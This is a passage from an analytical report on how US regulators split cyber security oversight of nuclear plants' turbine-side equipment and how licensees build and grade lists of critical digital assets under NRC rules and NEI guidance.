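Meanwhile, NERC had to give FERC a schedule for bringing nuclear plants under the CIP standards. FERC found the first version incomplete, and in an order of December 17, 2009, it asked for more information about the "scope of systems determination", NERC's name for deciding which equipment each regulator would oversee. As FERC later recounted, it also asked whether plants would have a deadline for requesting exemptions and whether NERC would have one for deciding on them.

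NERC then surveyed every plant at once. According to the law firm Balch & Bingham's note *NERC Seeks to Shorten Time for Comment on Survey* (2010), FERC wanted the division between the two regulators settled by October 2010, and NERC asked its board to cut the survey's public comment period from the usual 45 days to 14.

The "Bright-Line" survey asked each licensee to say, by June 24, 2010, which of its equipment was potentially subject to the CIP standards and which to the NRC's cyber rule. The NRC's *Talking Points*, which agency staff wrote for a 2020 discussion of balance-of-plant guidance, report that every licensee placed its entire balance of plant under the NRC. All gave the same reason, that compromising this equipment would affect reactivity, which made the equipment important to safety.

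The licensees' answers deserve some suspicion. FERC had expected the dividing line to vary from plant to plant, and the plants differ in design, age and ownership, yet no licensee identified a turbine-side system that mattered only to the grid. Many licensees had argued for a single regulator in their comments on FERC's 2008 proposal, and their answers gave them one. The answers may still have been roughly right for the big systems, because a fault in the turbine, the condenser or the feedwater pumps can force a reactor to shut down. They are much harder to believe for every digital component inside those systems.

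NERC accepted the answers with conditions. On August 9, 2010, it told the NRC that the transfer was acceptable if each licensee sent the NRC a letter listing the balance-of-plant equipment it considered important to safety and submitted a revised cyber security plan for approval. All the licensees sent the letter and committed to revising their plans. Because an approved plan is part of a plant's licensing basis, the licensees' survey answers became obligations.

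NERC reported to FERC on October 15, before the NRC had agreed to regulate the whole balance of plant. Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Status Report regarding Nuclear Balance-of-Plant Systems* (2010) explained that NERC could not set a final date until the NRC agreed, and that any system the NRC turned down would go back to the CIP standards. *Balance of Nuclear Plant Not Subject to CIP Standards* (2010), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, took the report to mean that the whole balance of plant already fell under the NRC.

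### The Commission's decision and the reactivity test

The NRC answered six days later, on October 21. In *Staff Requirements*, memorandum SRM-COMWCO-10-0001, the Commission's secretary, Annette Vietti-Cook (2010), informed the staff that the Commission had decided, "as a matter of policy", to interpret 10 CFR 73.54 as including balance-of-plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety". The memorandum's one-sentence explanation was that the NRC had the statutory authority and that using it would enhance nuclear safety and regulatory efficiency.

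Two years earlier, NRC staff had told FERC that their rule would not cover power continuity systems. The text of the rule had not changed since it took effect, and the Commission did not ask for public comment on the new reading. It asked the staff to report on whether the rule needed revising, but no revision followed.

The nexus condition also mattered legally because the NRC's authority comes from the need to protect the public from nuclear hazards. The Commission could therefore claim jurisdiction over turbine equipment only by connecting it to the reactor. It did not explain how close that connection had to be.

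A month later, the staff issued SECY-10-0153, a paper on implementing the decision, which the NRC's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2010* lists under November 19. *Endorsement of NEI White Paper*, by NEI's William Gross (2020), reports that the paper's test for a nexus was whether equipment in the balance of plant could "directly or indirectly affect reactivity". Equipment that met the test counted as important to safety and so fell under the cyber rule.

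NEI and FERC had argued over a different item in the rule, the one on support systems, which has an adverse-impact condition. The item on important-to-safety functions has no such condition, so the reactivity test was the only limit on which balance-of-plant equipment the rule covered.

The reactivity test was weak because it includes indirect effects and sets no minimum size for them. In a pressurized-water reactor, if the turbine draws more steam, the water returning to the core is cooler, and reactor power rises a little. Almost any control over steam, feedwater or the generator's load can therefore affect reactivity to some degree. According to Gross, licensees interpreted the test very differently. Some counted only disturbances that changed the reactor's heat output by more than 20 percent, while others counted any uncontrolled change. The more cautious licensees ended up with many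 more devices on their lists.

The jurisdictional question was settled soon after that. In a letter of November 26, 2010, the NRC told NERC that no balance-of-plant equipment would fall under the CIP standards, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Issues Letter to NERC Regarding CIP Standards and Nuclear Balance of Plant* (2010). The following March, FERC's *Order Dismissing Compliance Filing* (2011) dismissed NERC's plans for applying later versions of the standards to nuclear plants, which by then had no balance-of-plant equipment left to cover.

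In later guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the decision as bringing in digital assets that FERC's cyber security rules had previously covered. But plants had not yet had to comply with those rules. FERC had approved the schedule for them only in March 2010, and as NERC (2010) described it to FERC, no requirement would take effect until at least 18 months after the schedule itself did.

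### Where the line ended up

The NRC's responsibility extends through the turbine building to the edge of the grid. Under NEI 10-04, as quoted by Gross, the cyber rule covers balance-of-plant equipment "out to the first inter-tie with the offsite distribution system" if its compromise could cause an unplanned reactor shutdown or transient (a sudden disturbance in the plant's operation). That limit is close to the first breaker, which was the limit of the industry's voluntary program in 2008.

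The CIP standards draw the same boundary without referring to location. NERC's *CIP-002-5.1* exempts equipment that the NRC regulates "under a cyber security plan pursuant to 10 C.F.R. Section 73.54". This exemption is narrower than the 2008 wording, which exempted any facility the NRC regulated for any reason.

If a licensee persuaded the NRC that a turbine-side system had no connection with the reactor and belonged outside the plant's cyber plan, the system would lose its exemption from the CIP standards. A licensee that wants fewer obligations in the turbine building therefore has a reason to keep the equipment within the NRC's scope and ask the NRC for lighter requirements. NEI took that approach in 2020.

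### The grid standards start grading by size

In November 2012 NERC adopted CIP-002-5, which changed how grid companies classify their computer systems. Companies now rate each system's impact as high, medium or low, according to how much its loss, compromise or misuse could harm the reliable operation of the grid. The rating determines which controls apply.

A power station's rating depends largely on its size. Gross summarized the medium threshold in CIP-002-5.1a, the version in force in 2020, as 1,500 megawatts. The threshold applies to the highest net output the plant's generators could together deliver within a single interconnection (one of the large networks whose generators run in step) over the previous 12 months. He put the high-impact threshold at 3,000 megawatts. A smaller plant could still be rated medium if studies showed that it had to run to keep the grid reliable, or if its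 systems were important to certain limits and protection schemes that prevent blackouts from spreading. Gross expected most nuclear plants to be rated low.

The NRC's guidance had no equivalent. NEI had written it to match an earlier generation of CIP standards, so a nuclear plant had to apply the same controls to a turbine controller no matter how little the plant's output mattered to the grid. A gas-fired station of the same size could treat its turbine controller as low impact. Gross asked the NRC to let nuclear plants do much the same.

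His white paper proposed two changes to the industry guidance. The first would narrow the test for critical digital assets in the balance of plant, so that a device counts only if compromising it would cause an unplanned shutdown or transient "with the generated megawatts being reduced to zero within 15 minutes". The second would sort plants into NERC's three categories and base the controls for turbine-side assets on the plant's category.

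The argument for dividing the plant is strong if the balance of plant came under the NRC only to prevent a gap in protecting the grid, because there would then be no obvious reason to protect a nuclear plant's turbine more than any other plant's. Gross relied on this history but got the sequence backward, describing Order No. 706-B as a response to the NRC's 2010 decision when the order came 19 months earlier. However, the Commission had claimed the equipment because of its connection with radiological safety. A turbine trip at a nuclear plant, unlike one at a gas plant, can scram a reactor.

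Gross also argued on safety grounds for treating these assets lightly, because plants' accident analyses already cover the failure of balance-of-plant equipment and operators train to respond to it. This argument is persuasive for a single failure, but less so when an attacker has chosen several failures to happen together.

The 15-minute test is also narrower than the grid rule it came from. Under NERC's definition, which Gross quotes in full, a device is a "BES Cyber Asset" (BES is the bulk electric system, the high-voltage grid) if its compromise would, within 15 minutes, "adversely impact" equipment that the grid relies on. The definition does not require output to fall to zero. Companies must also ignore backups when judging the impact, whereas the NRC would let a plant leave out a fax machine because it also has a telephone.

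### Turbine controls at a 1,000-megawatt plant

Suppose a site has one pressurized-water reactor that produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, about a third of which becomes 1,000 megawatts of electricity. An attacker takes over the turbine's digital control system and closes the valves that let in steam. Electrical output drops to zero within seconds, and the reactor's protection system will usually trip the reactor.

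Under the CIP standards, this plant is 500 megawatts below the medium-impact threshold, so its turbine controls are low impact unless the grid depends on the plant for one of the special reasons.

Under the NRC's approach, the turbine controls are on the list whichever reading the licensee takes, because losing all 3,000 megawatts of heat is more than a 20 percent change and losing all electrical output within seconds meets NEI's 15-minute test. The white paper changes only how they must be protected. Previously, a turbine-side asset that could cause a scram needed an extra set of security controls. Under the white paper, a low-impact plant would treat the turbine controls as an ordinary balance-of-plant asset, although they can still scram the reactor.

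The effect on the list shows up with smaller equipment. Suppose an attacker uses a feedwater heater controller to send colder water toward the reactor, raising the reactor's power by 5 percent, or 150 megawatts of heat, while the generator keeps running.

| Reading of the reactivity test | Turbine controls (full loss of output) | Feedwater heater controller (150 MW more heat) |
|---|---|---|
| Any uncontrolled change in reactor power | Listed | Listed |
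| A change of more than 20 percent (600 MW of heat) | Listed | Not listed |
| Electrical output falls to zero within 15 minutes | Listed | Not listed |

The 15-minute limit produces some odd results near the cutoff. An attack that cut the plant's output from 1,000 megawatts to zero at a steady 100 megawatts a minute would take 10 minutes and count, but the same attack at 50 megawatts a minute would take 20 minutes and not count. This makes some sense because a slower change gives operators longer to react, but the 15-minute figure came from the grid rules and was not derived from how quickly a reactor crew can respond.

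A second identical unit would raise the site's combined output to 2,000 megawatts, above the medium threshold. But if the threshold depends on the output that one attack could remove, a control system serving a single turbine would still account for only 1,000 megawatts. Gross's summary refers both to a plant's aggregate capability and to the size of the loss, and these two measures can give the same device different ratings.

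### What the staff accepted

The NRC was already looking for ways to shorten plants' lists, and by July 2019 it had concluded in an internal assessment that the guidance on identifying critical digital assets needed further revision. The staff discussed NEI's proposal at a public meeting in January 2020, received a revised version in April, and sent back comments on July 14. Gross submitted the final version on July 23 and asked for an endorsement by the end of August.

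The NRC staff replied on August 14 in *Response to NEI White Paper* (2020). After comparing the changes with the 2010 decision, SECY-10-0153 and the NRC's original explanation of the rule, they concluded that the changes were consistent with 10 CFR 73.54 and the approved guidance. They also said the changes would not affect the scope of paragraph (a)(1), so balance-of-plant assets "that affect reactivity remain within the scope of the NRC's cyber oversight".

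The staff also wrote that the letter was "not an endorsement". They expected NEI to put the changes into future revisions of NEI 10-04 and NEI 13-10. A licensee that wanted to use the changes sooner had to ensure they did not make its cyber security plan less effective, and had to keep its analyses available for inspectors.

The letter does not explain how the scope could stay the same when the test for listing a device had become so much narrower. The feedwater heater controller affects reactivity, so by the staff's account it remains within the NRC's oversight, but it is not a critical digital asset under NEI's new test. Both can be true if the controller's system falls under paragraph (a)(1) while the analysis under paragraph (b)(1) finds that the controller itself doesn't need protection. The NRC relied on the same separation of systems from assets a year later, when it denied NEI's petition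 and left the long lists to guidance. The separation also has a practical advantage for everyone involved, because equipment that stays within the NRC's scope does not go back to FERC.

The outcome weakens one of the main arguments for a single regulator. The NRC took responsibility for the turbine building because of the reactor, but a decade later its staff accepted grading turbine equipment by how much electricity the grid would lose. Nuclear plants had one regulator, but it adopted the grid regulator's criteria about eight years late. Plants did avoid a second set of inspections, and the NRC could still examine a turbine-side device for its effect on the reactor, which FERC would have had no reason to do.

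Plants have since rewritten their cyber security plans to include balance-of-plant systems, Utility Dive reported when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its main cyber guide in 2023. The NRC still cites the October 2010 decision in its guidance.

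## Building the list of critical digital assets

The NRC's rule reaches from the reactor out to the grid connection, and a licensee has to find the computers inside that boundary that need protection. NEI 10-04 and the NRC staff's Regulatory Guide 5.71 each set out a method. The fullest public account of the staff's method is in the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft revision of the guide that the staff published for comment that February and finalized a year later.

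### The team and the inventory

The licensee first gives a senior manager the authority to sponsor and fund the program and makes that manager accountable for it. A written policy sets out what other departments must provide to the team that builds the list. The team needs people who understand digital controls and networks, people who understand plant operations and safety, and people from physical security and emergency preparedness. The operations and safety members have the hardest job because they must trace a weakness in one device through the plant to determine how it would affect a protected function.

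The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the team to decide which digital assets are critical without regard to operational goals such as cost. This protects the team from pressure by a plant manager who wants a shorter list, but it also means nobody on the team has a reason to ask whether the list is too long.

Next, the team inventories the plant's systems, which number in the hundreds. It starts with systems rather than devices because it would otherwise have to judge thousands of parts without knowing what each one was for. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, the NRC has six categories of systems: safety, security, emergency preparedness, control, data acquisition and business. For example, turbine controls are control systems, and the computers on which workers read procedures are business systems.

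The team can find much of what it needs in existing documents. The staff suggest the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the design and how the plant would respond to accidents, and its probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various failures are to damage the core. They also suggest the technical specifications in the license and the records kept under the Maintenance Rule. For the turbine building, the team can also use the licensee's answers to the 2010 Bright-Line survey.

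### The screening questions

For each system, the team works out the worst that could happen if the system failed or an attacker took it over. At this stage it ignores any existing measures that would soften the result. Then it applies the staff's six criteria, which amount to these questions:

1. Does the system perform a safety, security or emergency preparedness (SSEP) function, or does such a function rely on it?
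2. Could it affect an SSEP function, or a critical system or asset that performs one?
3. Does it offer a pathway that an attacker could use to reach a critical system or asset and harm an SSEP function?
4. Does it support a critical system or asset?
5. Does it protect any of these from cyber attack?
6. Is it balance-of-plant equipment that affects reactivity and could cause an unplanned shutdown or transient?

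A system is critical if the answer to any of these questions is yes. The team then asks nearly the same questions about the digital devices and programs that belong to critical systems, protect them or connect to them, and one yes makes a device or program a critical digital asset (CDA). The team needs both stages because a critical system may not be digital. For example, a pump that starts through a mechanical relay can belong to a critical system without adding anything to the list of CDAs.

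Four of the six questions refer to other critical systems and assets, so each new entry can bring in more. If the cabinet that trips the reactor is on the list, the controller for the room's ventilation goes on too, because it supports the cabinet. The laptop that programs the controller is then added, and so is the server that sends the laptop its updates. Each addition is reasonable under the question about support, and there is no obvious place to stop.

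The rule covers support systems only if compromising them would adversely impact safety, security, or emergency preparedness functions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes this condition when it explains how to analyze support systems but omits it from the criterion itself. A team that follows the explanation can leave out an update server if nothing sent through it could disturb a trip cabinet, while a team that works from the criterion alone will list it.

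Pathways are similarly unclear. A device is a CDA if the answer to the pathway question is yes, yet the staff also say that a device that communicates with a CDA need not become one "simply because of the pathway", although the licensee should protect it. The two statements are probably compatible if a licensee must secure every route an attacker could use but can sometimes do so by protecting the connection instead of listing the device at the other end as a CDA. To keep a pathway out of NRC inspections, the licensee must show in a documented analysis that no attack could travel along it.

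### Tracing connections, walking the plant and keeping records

For every asset on the draft list, the team traces what connects to it. Direct connections run over a wire or a radio link, sometimes through several other devices. As in the 2004 method, data carried by hand counts as an indirect connection. The staff also count an asset as indirectly connected if it sits behind a device that lets data flow in only one direction, since an attacker may find another way in.

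The rule treats a standalone machine, one with no data connection to anything, the same as a networked one. A technician can still plug in an infected drive or attach a laptop to diagnose a fault. A contractor can also add a component with a built-in radio without anybody realizing that the machine is no longer standalone.

The team then checks its paperwork against the plant. In the walkdown, team members start at the asset and follow each cable to its end. They check the locks on the cabinet, the settings on any firewall along the route, and the power, ventilation and fire suppression the asset depends on. If they can't physically follow a cable, they may use an electronic test that confirms the connection at least as well. Any connection missing from the drawings, or any cable on the drawings that isn't in the plant, has to be explained and corrected.

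For each asset, the licensee records its function, how its compromise would affect the critical system and the SSEP function, and the routes by which an attacker could reach it. The staff's list of records covers only the systems and assets the team found critical. A sensible licensee will keep equally good records of those it judged not critical, because inspectors look for omissions and the engineer who made the decision may have retired by the time of an inspection.

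A plant has to repeat the analysis when its equipment changes, and new technology brings new devices to judge. *Cyber Security Evaluation of II&C Technologies* (Thomas, Thow and colleagues, 2014) shows how this works before a plant has bought anything. For the Department of Energy, a team with experience of utility cyber programs assessed a set of digital tools then in development for existing plants. It judged that seven would be CDAs, one of which the cyber security requirements of the time would have prohibited. The team's main worry was wireless communication, which plants' cyber plans did not allow in safety-related and important-to-safety systems.

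A technology's connections and uses mattered more than its sophistication. Software that monitored equipment for signs of wear would not be a CDA if it took its data from a business server and nobody used it to control the plant or make operating decisions. Computer-based procedures for field workers would probably count as tools, like test equipment, if they did not need live readings from the plant. Most of the new technologies in the control room would be CDAs.

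### Five devices through the questions

Suppose a plant with a pressurized-water reactor has five devices. The feedwater controller sets how much water flows to the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils it. This is different from the controller on a feedwater heater, which affects only the water's temperature. The plant process computer collects and displays readings from around the site. Security staff use the badge-access workstation to set who can open which doors. The fax machine sends emergency notices to the county over its own telephone line. The handheld calibrator exchanges data with the instruments it checks.

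| Device | Performs a function | Affects one | Pathway | Supports | Protects from cyber attack | Turbine side, could trip the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater controller | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Plant process computer | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No | No |
| Badge-access workstation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Fax machine | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No | No |
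| Handheld calibrator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The feedwater controller is the easiest to classify. If an attacker stops the flow, the water level in the steam generators falls and the protection system trips the reactor within minutes. Analysts might disagree about whether the controller performs an important-to-safety function or affects one, but it goes on the list either way. They could reasonably disagree about whether to list the smaller parts around it, such as a local display that shows the flow but cannot change it.

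The plant process computer is a borderline case. It controls nothing, so it can't directly cause physical damage, but operators rely on its data. At many plants it calculates the reactor's heat output, which operators use to stay within the licensed limit, and an attacker who altered one input could lead them to run the reactor slightly above that limit. Some plants also use it to show the reactor's condition in an emergency. It is connected to systems throughout the plant, although a one-way device between it and the safety systems would greatly reduce the danger from those connections. The best reason to leave it off the list would be evidence that operators check its readings against independent gauges before acting on them. Without that evidence, it is better to list it.

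The badge-access workstation performs a security function because someone who controls it can give an intruder's badge access to a vital area. People are likely to disagree about whether to list a second workstation in the same office that can only print reports of who went where. An attacker might use those reports to learn the guards' habits, and the rule covers data confidentiality, but it is hard to say which security function would fail.

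The fax machine performs an emergency preparedness function. At this stage a strict analyst won't count the telephone as a reason to leave the fax off the list, because the team is supposed to ignore existing mitigating measures. Another analyst could fairly reply that the telephone isn't a mitigating measure, because staff normally warn the county by telephone first and use the fax only to confirm.

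A handheld calibrator is easy to miss because it spends most of its time in a drawer. Even without a data connection to carry an attacker's code, a calibrator that reads 2 percent high could lead a technician to set every instrument wrong by the same amount. A plant that compares several instruments to catch one bad reading would not detect the error, because they would all agree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets a licensee treat such equipment either as a critical digital asset or under its controls for portable devices, so two plants can protect the same kind of calibrator and only one will have it on the list.

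### From a handful to thousands

According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 13-10* (2014), the industry had expected each plant to identify a handful of CDAs. Plants identified hundreds, and some may have identified thousands. The rule covers the computers that shut down and cool the reactor, and the early estimate might have been about right for those alone. But it also covers the guard force, the emergency staff and everything that supports them, and the October 2010 decision added the turbine building.

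In denying NEI's petition, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that it too had underestimated how long the lists would be, but it gave no corrected figure. It said it was separately reviewing how it estimates the cost of new rules and expected revised guidance to shorten the lists and reduce costs.

People outside the industry can't easily check whether that happened. No plant seems to have published the length of its list before and after the guidance changed, and the NRC's public account of the problem doesn't give totals by plant. The benchmarking figures in NEI's petition are industry-wide percentages. They suggest that most of the growth was in assets unrelated to safety-related functions, since fewer than one listed asset in ten had to do with those functions.

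### Why caution made sense

The NRC attributed the long lists to cautious licensees. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because the licensees had good reasons to be cautious, several of which the NRC had given them.

Thomas and colleagues recount that after plants submitted their cyber security plans, the NRC sent back 136 requests for more information, and the two sides agreed on a schedule of seven interim milestones. These included forming the team and identifying the critical systems and assets, and plants had to complete all seven by December 31, 2012.

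The NRC did not accept NEI 10-04 for general use until July 2012, about five months before the deadline. It accepted Revision 2 with two exceptions, both of which put equipment back in scope. The NRC said the document wrongly excluded some computer systems that belonged to plants' security programs, and that its text on support equipment could lead readers to exclude digital test and maintenance equipment. A licensee that had relied on the industry's guide to exclude such equipment would have had to add it to its list.

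Licensees also could not yet know how much a long list would cost them. NEI 13-10, NEI's guide to deciding how much protection each asset needs, came out in January 2014, more than a year after the deadline for making the list. As late as November 2014, Thomas and colleagues wrote that the NRC did not recognize risk-based assessments of digital assets, so a licensee had little hope of excluding a device by arguing that an attack on it was unlikely.

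Suppose a plant needs 40 hours of engineering work to justify leaving a device off the list, and 10 hours a year to keep it on. Listing a fax machine then takes less work for the first four years. It also avoids an argument with an inspector, so a team with a December deadline will list it.

The same calculation comes out differently for the backup valve position indicators in the comments on NEI's petition. If a plant has 300 of them and one analysis could cover them all, the analysis takes 40 hours, while listing them takes 3,000 hours every year. The risk of a violation can explain why a plant would list them anyway, since doing the analysis would save time.

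The violations may have had milder consequences than licensees feared, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not cite those who had made a good-faith effort on the first seven milestones. But a licensee making its list in 2012 could hardly count on this leniency, and NEI complained that even minor findings gave the public the impression that a plant's cyber security was poor.

A long list was a reasonable choice for each licensee, but across the industry it meant a great deal of work on equipment that posed little danger. Plants could not confidently shorten their lists until the NRC agreed to accept the reasons for doing so.

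### How a device comes off the list

The internal assessment that found the guidance on identifying CDAs inadequate ran from January to July 2019. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its Cyber Security Branch consulted people outside the agency and drew up an action plan. The assessment made the NRC receptive to proposals, but it did not remove any device from a list or set a condition for doing so. Over the next two years, NEI sent the NRC four white papers: the one on the balance of plant, and others on emergency preparedness, safety and security.

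The emergency preparedness paper came first. NEI discussed it with the NRC at a public meeting in November 2019 and submitted it in April 2020. The NRC replied in May that the changes were consistent with its approved approaches, but it did not endorse them. A licensee can leave an emergency preparedness asset off the list if there is an alternate means of performing the same function.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2014), the first version of NEI 13-10, already had a section on emergency functions that a plant maintains through alternate means. But NEI 13-10 covers how much protection an asset needs once it is listed. Moving alternate means into NEI 10-04 let a licensee cite the telephone as a reason not to list the fax machine at all.

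The safety paper covered safety-related and important-to-safety equipment, except on the turbine side. NEI revised it after a public meeting in June 2020, and that August the NRC found the method consistent with the industry's model cyber security plan. In substance, a licensee that wants to drop an asset from the list still has to show that compromising it could not adversely affect a safety function, though the NRC's reply does not spell out this test. Russell Felts, the acting division director who sent the reply, required the licensee to keep its analysis available to inspectors.

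NEI had more difficulty with the security paper, which it submitted in December 2020. In March 2021 the NRC sent back comments instead of accepting it. NEI submitted a revised version in June, and the staff accepted it before NEI finished the next revision of NEI 10-04. The staff's caution is understandable, since in 2012 they had objected, among other things, that the guide left out security systems it should have covered. Under the revised guidance, a licensee can drop an asset that supports a security function if the licensee has an alternate means of providing that support. It cannot drop an asset that performs the security function itself on that basis.

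NEI put the changes from the four papers into Revision 3 of NEI 10-04 and submitted it in October 2021. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff accepted the revision "in its entirety" in a letter of May 20, 2022, *NRC Review of NEI 10-04*, noting that it now defined "security function" and no longer excluded certain security systems as a class. The staff had settled their other objection from 2012, over test equipment, in a 2017 answer to an industry question, which NEI planned to add to its model cyber security plan.

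The letter also limits when a licensee can rely on alternate means. Guidance written for one type of asset cannot justify leaving out another type. A plant that leaves out a fax machine because staff can use the telephone cannot use the same reasoning to leave out a safety instrument that has a second gauge as backup.

The new approach seems to conflict with the staff's instruction to ignore existing mitigating measures, which they had repeated in the draft guide three months before the letter. The two can be reconciled if the instruction applies when the team identifies critical systems and the credit applies when it identifies the assets within them. On that reading, the emergency notification system stays critical, but the fax machine inside it does not have to be a CDA.

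Of the five devices, only the fax machine clearly comes off the list. The feedwater controller stays because losing feedwater would meet the 15-minute test for turbine-side equipment. The badge-access workstation stays because it performs a security function, but one that only prints reports may come off if guards can get the same information another way. The calibrator stays in scope whether or not the licensee calls it a CDA. The plant process computer depends on what the plant uses it for. If its only protected role is to help staff judge how serious an emergency is, it may come off if they can do that from the control room gauges. If it also supports a safety function, having the gauges doesn't justify removing it under this guidance.

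Even the fax machine should come off the list only if the telephone is independent of it. If both run through the plant's digital telephone exchange, one intrusion can disable both. This is the reason to reexamine redundancy, diversity and common-cause failure with cyber attacks in mind, as a commenter on NEI's petition had asked the NRC to do.

A device dropped from the list still has some protection. Thomas and colleagues note that a company's general computer security standards usually apply to devices that are not CDAs. But these standards are meant for business computers and would do little to stop somebody tampering with a calibrator.

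### Signs that a list is too long or too short

An entry probably doesn't belong on the list if nobody can complete the sentence "if an attacker controlled this, the following protected function would fail". Long runs of identical devices with the same copied justification, like the valve indicators, are another bad sign. So are chains of support equipment in which each item was listed because of the one before it, and nobody has checked whether the last could still affect the plant. If emergency equipment with a well-tested substitute is still listed, the licensee probably hasn't revisited the list since 2022.

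A licensee should worry about a short list if it includes no laptops or test equipment and no separate program controls them. The licensee should also worry if the team left out standalone machines because they have no network connection, or left out a whole class of security equipment without looking at individual devices. Excluding a device because it has a backup is also a concern if nobody has tested the backup or if the two share a cable.

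The walkdown is the best check on both kinds of error. If the team keeps finding cables that are missing from the drawings, it has been relying on inaccurate drawings, and its reasons for leaving devices off the list are unreliable too. A list that has not changed after a major digital upgrade also deserves a second look, because replacing analog gauges with digital ones adds devices the team has never assessed.

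## Grading the listed assets by consequence

To take a device off the list, a licensee has to show that compromising it could not harm a protected function. Many devices fail that test but are not very dangerous. An attacker who took over the ventilation in an electronics room could eventually disable the equipment inside, but it would take hours, and somebody might notice in time. A licensee that uses NEI 13-10, which is meant for devices like this, keeps the device on the list and sets its controls by what an attacker could do with it and how quickly.

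### The full catalog for every device

Under the model plan in NEI 08-09, a licensee must work through a catalog of security controls for each critical digital asset. The technical controls include password rules and limits on who can log in. The operational and management controls include training, maintenance and incident response. The licensee must implement each control, provide an alternative, or record why the control does not apply to the device. An alternative must block the same route of attack and protect the device at least as well as the original control.

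This work is reasonable for a controller on an emergency pump, but a licensee with a thousand CDAs had to do it for each one, including pagers.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) based its shortcut on section 3.1.6 of the plan, which permits alternatives. NEI argues that if compromising a device can do little harm, a short set of baseline controls gives it "equal protection" to a device with all the technical controls. The baseline controls don't make the device as hard to break into, so the protection is equal only when measured by the danger to the plant. That measure is sensible because the rule exists to protect functions, but it depends on grading the device correctly.

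The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found the first version acceptable on February 3, 2014, four months before NEI petitioned to change the rule itself. The petition still had a purpose because grading reduces the controls a device needs but not the other duties that come with listing it.

### Eight versions of the guide

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 0 | January 2014 | Divided CDAs into direct and indirect |
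| Revision 1 | September 2014 | Added an assessment form and worked examples |
| Revision 2 | December 2014 | Added ready-made assessments for a type of direct asset |
| Revision 3 | After December 2014 | Lightened the treatment of some balance-of-plant assets |
| Revision 4 | Before February 2017 | Added more ready-made assessments |
| Revision 5 | February 2017 | Set out four classes, after a 2016 workshop with industry and NRC observers |
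| Revision 6 | August 2017 | Changed wording that the NRC had rejected |
| Revision 7 | October 2021 | Followed NEI's four white papers of 2020 and 2021 |

Revision 5 defined an indirect asset by its effect on "safety-related" and security functions, where Revision 2 had referred to "safety". The narrower term leaves out equipment that is important to safety but not safety-related, so a licensee could have graded a device as indirect even if an attacker could use it to disable such equipment immediately. In July 2017 the NRC (2017) told NEI that the term was not acceptable. NEI issued a corrected version within weeks, and the NRC (2017) endorsed it on September 7.

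Revision 7 is the version now in use. Michele Sampson, an NRC division director, accepted it "in its entirety" in May 2022 (Sampson, 2022, *NRC Review of NEI 13-10, “Cyber Security Control Assessments,” Revision 7*). According to InfraShield's *NEI 2026 Cyber Security Implementation Workshop*, a vendor's account of an industry meeting, the NRC has also approved a new revision of NEI 08-09, the catalog that the guide draws on, for licensees that choose to adopt it, and the Salem and Hope Creek plants are among the first to do so.

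The grading of digital turbine controls has loosened since December 2014. At that time, the Nuclear Energy Institute listed them as an example of a direct asset, which needs the full catalog of security controls. Its other examples included digital feedwater controls and any device that could change the plant's electrical output by 300 megawatts or more in under 15 minutes. NEI dropped these examples in Revision 3. By Revision 5, turbine controls needed seven baseline security controls, plus six technical ones if an attacker could use them to trip the reactor. The white paper that Gross submitted in 2020 deleted the extra six. For plants whose loss would matter little to the grid, it also dropped the requirement to check turbine controls against the baseline.

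The turbine's effect on the reactor had not changed in those six years. The classification of the 300-megawatt example changed even more. Suppose an attacker could use a device to cut a 1,000-megawatt plant to 600 megawatts in ten minutes. That device was a direct asset in 2014, but under the 2020 wording it isn't a balance-of-plant CDA at all, because output does not fall to zero.

### Four classes and what each one needs

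The four classes in Revision 5 are emergency preparedness, balance of plant, indirect and direct. The 2020 white paper kept all four and redrew the line between two kinds of balance-of-plant asset. The assessment form takes the licensee through these questions in order:

1. Does the asset serve only emergency preparedness, and do staff have an independent way to do the same job? If so, it is an emergency preparedness asset.
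2. Is the asset on the list only because it is turbine-side equipment that can affect reactivity and cause an unplanned shutdown or transient? If so, it is a balance-of-plant asset.
3. If an attacker compromised the asset, would staff detect it and compensate before a safety or security function suffered? If so, it is indirect.
4. If none of these applies, it is direct.

An asset with several functions takes the most demanding class that any of them requires. Direct is the default class, so a licensee never has to prove that an asset belongs in it. This is the best feature of the design, because an engineer who runs out of time or evidence ends up protecting the asset too much rather than too little.

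The guide has seven baseline controls:

- (a) The asset is inside the protected area, or in a vital area, or has equivalent physical protection.
- (b) Neither the asset nor anything connected to it has wireless networking.
- (c) The asset and anything connected to it have no outside connection, or sit behind a device that lets data flow only one way.
- (d) The licensee controls the use of portable drives and mobile devices on it.
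- (e) The licensee reviews changes before making them, to confirm that they open no new pathway and do not make the asset direct.
- (f) Staff regularly check that the equipment works, often enough to catch an attack before it does harm.
- (g) The licensee keeps verifying that the other controls remain in place.

| Class | What the licensee must show | Minimum technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | An independent, documented alternative, with trained staff and regular checks | (d) to (g) |
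| Balance of plant, Revision 5 | The reactivity question is the only reason for listing it | (a) to (g), plus six more if it could trip the reactor |
| Balance of plant, 2020 white paper | Its compromise could cut output to zero within 15 minutes | Existing plant programs at a low-impact plant; (a) to (g) at a medium- or high-impact one |
| Indirect | Staff would detect a compromise and prevent its effect in time | (a) to (g) |
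| Direct | Nothing | All that apply in the catalog, or alternatives |

These are minimums for technical protection. The licensee must still address the operational and management controls for every class, but for the three lighter classes it can mostly rely on existing plant programs.

For emergency preparedness assets, the guide's worked example is an automatic system that calls in off-duty staff. A contractor runs it from Tennessee, with a backup site in Arizona. If the system fails, people at the power company's operations center call the staff themselves over the corporate telephone system. The plant activates the automatic system every quarter, checks the call-out list every 180 days, and runs a tabletop exercise on the backup method with the operations center every two years. With this evidence, the system needs only controls (d) to (g).

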